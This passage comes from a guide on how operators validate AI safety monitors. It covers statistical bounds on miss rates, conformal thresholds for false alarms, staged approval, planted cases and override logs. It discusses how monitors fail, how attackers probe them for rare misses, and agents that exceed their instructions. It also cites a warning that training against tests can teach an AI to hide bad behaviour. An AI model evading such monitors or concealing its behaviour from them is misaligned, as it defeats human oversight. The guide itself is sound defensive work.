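A monitor could catch all 300 harmful cases in a test by luck and still have a true miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n independent cases in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of catching all 300 is about 5%, so a perfect test result supports a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

For other sample sizes, set (1 − m)ⁿ equal to 0.05. When m is small, (1 − m)ⁿ is close to e^(−mn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So mn is about 3, and

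upper limit on the miss rate ≈ 3/n

In the worked example, this gives:

| Miss rate to support | Misses a year at that rate | Harmful test cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 365 | 30 |
| 1% | 37 | 300 |
| 0.1% | About 4 | 3,000 |
| 0.03% | 1 | About 11,000 |
| 0.0024% (SIL 1 by the hourly measure) | 1 in 11 years | 125,000 |

To support a claim of one miss a year, the operator must test the monitor on about three years' worth of harmful outputs without a miss. One miss raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. An operator whose monitor misses one case in 300 can therefore claim only that the miss rate is at most 1.6%. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases of overreach, so even with a perfect score, the true miss rate could have been up to about 6%.

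The same formula applies to false blocks. If a monitor flags none of 3,000 harmless cases, its false-positive rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Harmless cases are easy to collect, because the service produces nearly a million a day. Misses are harder to measure. The monitor in the worked example misses only one harmful output a day, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs would have about a 1% chance of containing it. The operator therefore has to collect harmful cases from past incidents or create them.

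Those cases must be independent and resemble real harmful use. If a tester takes 30 attacks and writes 100 paraphrases of each, the evidence may be closer to 30 cases than to 3,000, and the limit closer to 10% than to 0.1%. The formula also doesn't cover an attacker who looks for rare misses. Even with a 0.1% miss rate, one in 1,000 attempts succeeds, and software can make 1,000 attempts quickly.

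Developers can also overestimate a monitor's reliability by reusing a test. Suppose they try 20 versions of a monitor on the same 300 cases, and every version has a true miss rate of 1%. Each version has a 5% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one gets it is about 64% if the results are independent. The developers should use one set of cases to choose the best version and a fresh set to measure its miss rate.

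### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

An operator can also decide how many false alarms are acceptable and set the monitor's threshold accordingly. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple way to do this. Its CRC monitor uses conformal risk control, a statistical method for keeping an average error rate below a chosen limit.

A separate model gives each step of an answer a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. To set it, the operator collects n safe conversations and counts how many, k, would cause an alarm at each possible threshold. The operator then picks the highest threshold for which

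(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the acceptable false-alarm rate. The added 1 allows for the chance that a small sample looks better than later traffic. With 999 safe conversations and a 1% limit, the threshold may cause at most nine false alarms. With fewer than 99 conversations, even a threshold that causes none fails the test.

This guarantee holds on average over many samples. In the example with 999 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be above 1% for nearly half of the samples, though usually not far above. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version, which keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, the operator could accept only about four false alarms in the sample instead of nine. The researchers suggest the stricter version when a single violation has serious consequences and the operator has enough data.

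The guarantee doesn't ensure that the monitor catches much harm. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article summarising the research, reports that with a 20% false-alarm limit, the CRC monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset but only 32% in another. The safety scores came from a model trained to detect harm in that dataset in the first test, and from a general-purpose safety classifier in the second.

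A 20% limit would also be far too high for most blocking monitors. At the service in the worked example, it could mean 200,000 false blocks a day, and even a 5% limit could mean 50,000. The same method can support a 0.1% limit given enough safe conversations, but the monitor would probably catch less harm.

The operator can use the method to limit misses instead of false alarms, but this requires a sample of harmful conversations and usually causes more false alarms. Better safety scores can reduce both misses and false alarms. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a dedicated checker of mathematical reasoning with the answering model's own confidence, detection fell from above 90% to around 50% at a false-alarm limit of about 30%.

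### What breaks the guarantee

The main condition is that later conversations come from the same mix as the sample. Statisticians call this exchangeability. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines it as meaning that reordering the old and new cases doesn't change their joint probability.

Launching the product in another country or releasing a new version of the AI model can break this condition. Blocking can break it too, because blocked users rephrase their requests and attackers change tactics. An operator who sets a threshold while the monitor is silent may therefore need to adjust it soon after blocking begins. If some labels in the sample are wrong, the method controls the rate of disagreement with the labels instead of the rate of real mistakes.

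The operator also needs to limit the right quantity. *CORA* (2026) describes a similar method that sets a limit, such as 1%, on the average rate at which agents carry out harmful actions without approval. Only 0.001% of outputs in the worked example are harmful, so a monitor that blocked nothing would meet that limit. The operator would need to limit the share of harmful actions that get through, or choose a limit far below the base rate.

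Calibration worked reasonably well in one set of tests on automated security decisions. In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), the calibrated method met a 5% error target in 16 of 18 set-ups, while a simple method without calibration met it in 12. In one set-up, an ordinary threshold tuned on the same data was just as useful as the calibrated method.

### Approval in four stages

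An operator doesn't have to decide everything before launch. It can give the monitor more authority as evidence accumulates, for example in these stages:

| Stage | What to measure | Evidence needed to move on | Who decides | What sends the monitor back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run silently | Precision, misses of planted cases, delay | Enough checked flags to estimate precision, and at least 300 fresh harmful cases | The monitor's developers and the team that will receive alerts | A broken data feed or major redesign restarts the tests |
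| 2. Alert only | Response time, alerts per reviewer, share of harms stopped (q) | Precision above the blocking threshold with 95% confidence | A safety lead outside the development team | Reviewers can't keep up, or precision falls sharply |
| 3. Block a narrow class | False blocks, successful appeals, harm prevented | Several weeks in which blocking costs less than alerting | The safety lead and the owner of the affected product | Precision falls below the blocking threshold, or users can't get wrong blocks reversed |
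| 4. Widen | The same measures for each new class | A separate test of each class | The same people, plus senior management for severe harms | A change in the model, tools or users that the tests don't cover |

In the silent stage, the operator can measure how often the monitor would block harmless work without blocking anything. In the worked example, a day's flags include 9 harmful outputs among 1,009. If reviewers checked them all, the operator could be 95% confident that precision was above about 0.47%. At $10,000 per harm, with reviewers stopping half the harms, a block costs less than an alert when precision is above 0.3%. One day of checking could therefore justify blocking, even though showing that misses were very rare would take thousands of harmful test cases.

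But the operator can't know that reviewers stop half the harms until it sends them real or planted alerts, which is why the second stage is useful. If reviewers stopped 95%, the blocking threshold would rise to about 2.9%, and the operator would do better to keep the monitor on alerts.

For the third stage, the operator should choose a class of actions where the monitor is unusually precise and a false block is easy to undo. An agent's attempt to delete a database with no backup is a good candidate. The operator could block those attempts and keep sending alerts about everything else. Before it extends blocking to outgoing emails, it should test the monitor on emails separately, because success with deletions is weak evidence of success with emails.

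The draft IEC rules on independence suggest that the monitor's developers shouldn't approve their own work. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend a written case that records doubts about the evidence and how the team answered them. They advise decision-makers to ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether they could recover. Allowing the monitor to block only a narrow class of outputs at first limits that harm.

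The stages need adjusting for different kinds of monitor. Running a bioweapons monitor silently on live traffic could let a catastrophic answer through, so a company should test it on artificial attacks and stored conversations, then launch with broad blocking and narrow it later. When a monitor watches for an agent that might exceed its instructions, users can help judge whether each flag was right. When it watches for ordinary task failure, precision isn't enough to justify blocking, and the operator also needs a pilot that compares finished tasks with and without interruption.

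The response to a failing monitor should depend on the kind of error. If it blocks too many harmless outputs, returning it to alerts spares users those interruptions. If it misses too much harm, removing its power to block would let more harm through, so the operator should usually keep the blocks, stop any plans to widen them and add another safeguard. After a change to the model, the new monitor can run silently while the old one continues to block.

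### Planted cases, appeals and overrides

Planted cases are the AI equivalent of proof tests in an industrial plant. Every hour, for example, an automatic test could send the monitor a few harmful requests that it is known to catch, and confirm that the block takes effect. The test should cover the whole path from the input to the block, without letting anything dangerous run. If a software update disables the monitor and the operator tests it weekly, the fault will last three and a half days on average, long enough for 35 harmful outputs. With hourly tests, it will last half an hour on average, and most such faults will end before a harmful output appears.

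Cases the monitor has already seen can show that it is still running, but the operator needs new ones to estimate its miss rate. Developers should not train the monitor on the cases they will use to test it. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, warns that training an AI to pass tests for bad behaviour can teach it to hide that behaviour. Similarly, a monitor trained on its own test cases can score well on them but miss cases that are slightly different.

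The operator also needs to decide beforehand how many misses should trigger an investigation. Suppose it plants 100 fresh cases a week and investigates if the monitor misses four or more. If the true miss rate is 1%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the miss rate rises to 10%, the test will detect the change in the first week about 99% of the time.

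Appeals provide evidence about false blocks. Someone who didn't build the monitor should review each appeal quickly, and a successful appeal should restore the user's work as well as correct the record. Because many people won't bother to appeal and some attackers will, the operator should also check a random sample of all blocks, including unchallenged ones.

Every override needs a log entry that records the blocked action, the monitor's version and score, who allowed the action and why, and what happened next. If the same rule accounts for most overrides and reviewers find that the blocked actions were harmless, the operator should change the rule or return it to raising alerts only.

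Operators also need reports from outside the monitoring system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It also notes that AI has no widely used system for recording near misses, although mature high-risk industries study them routinely. A blocked attack is a near miss, and counting them helps an operator estimate its demand rate. The records should show changes to an agent's permissions and who approved them, so that investigators can tell whether the monitor failed or somebody bypassed it. Since these logs may contain private conversations, the operator should restrict access to them and delete them once the investigation and any appeal are over.
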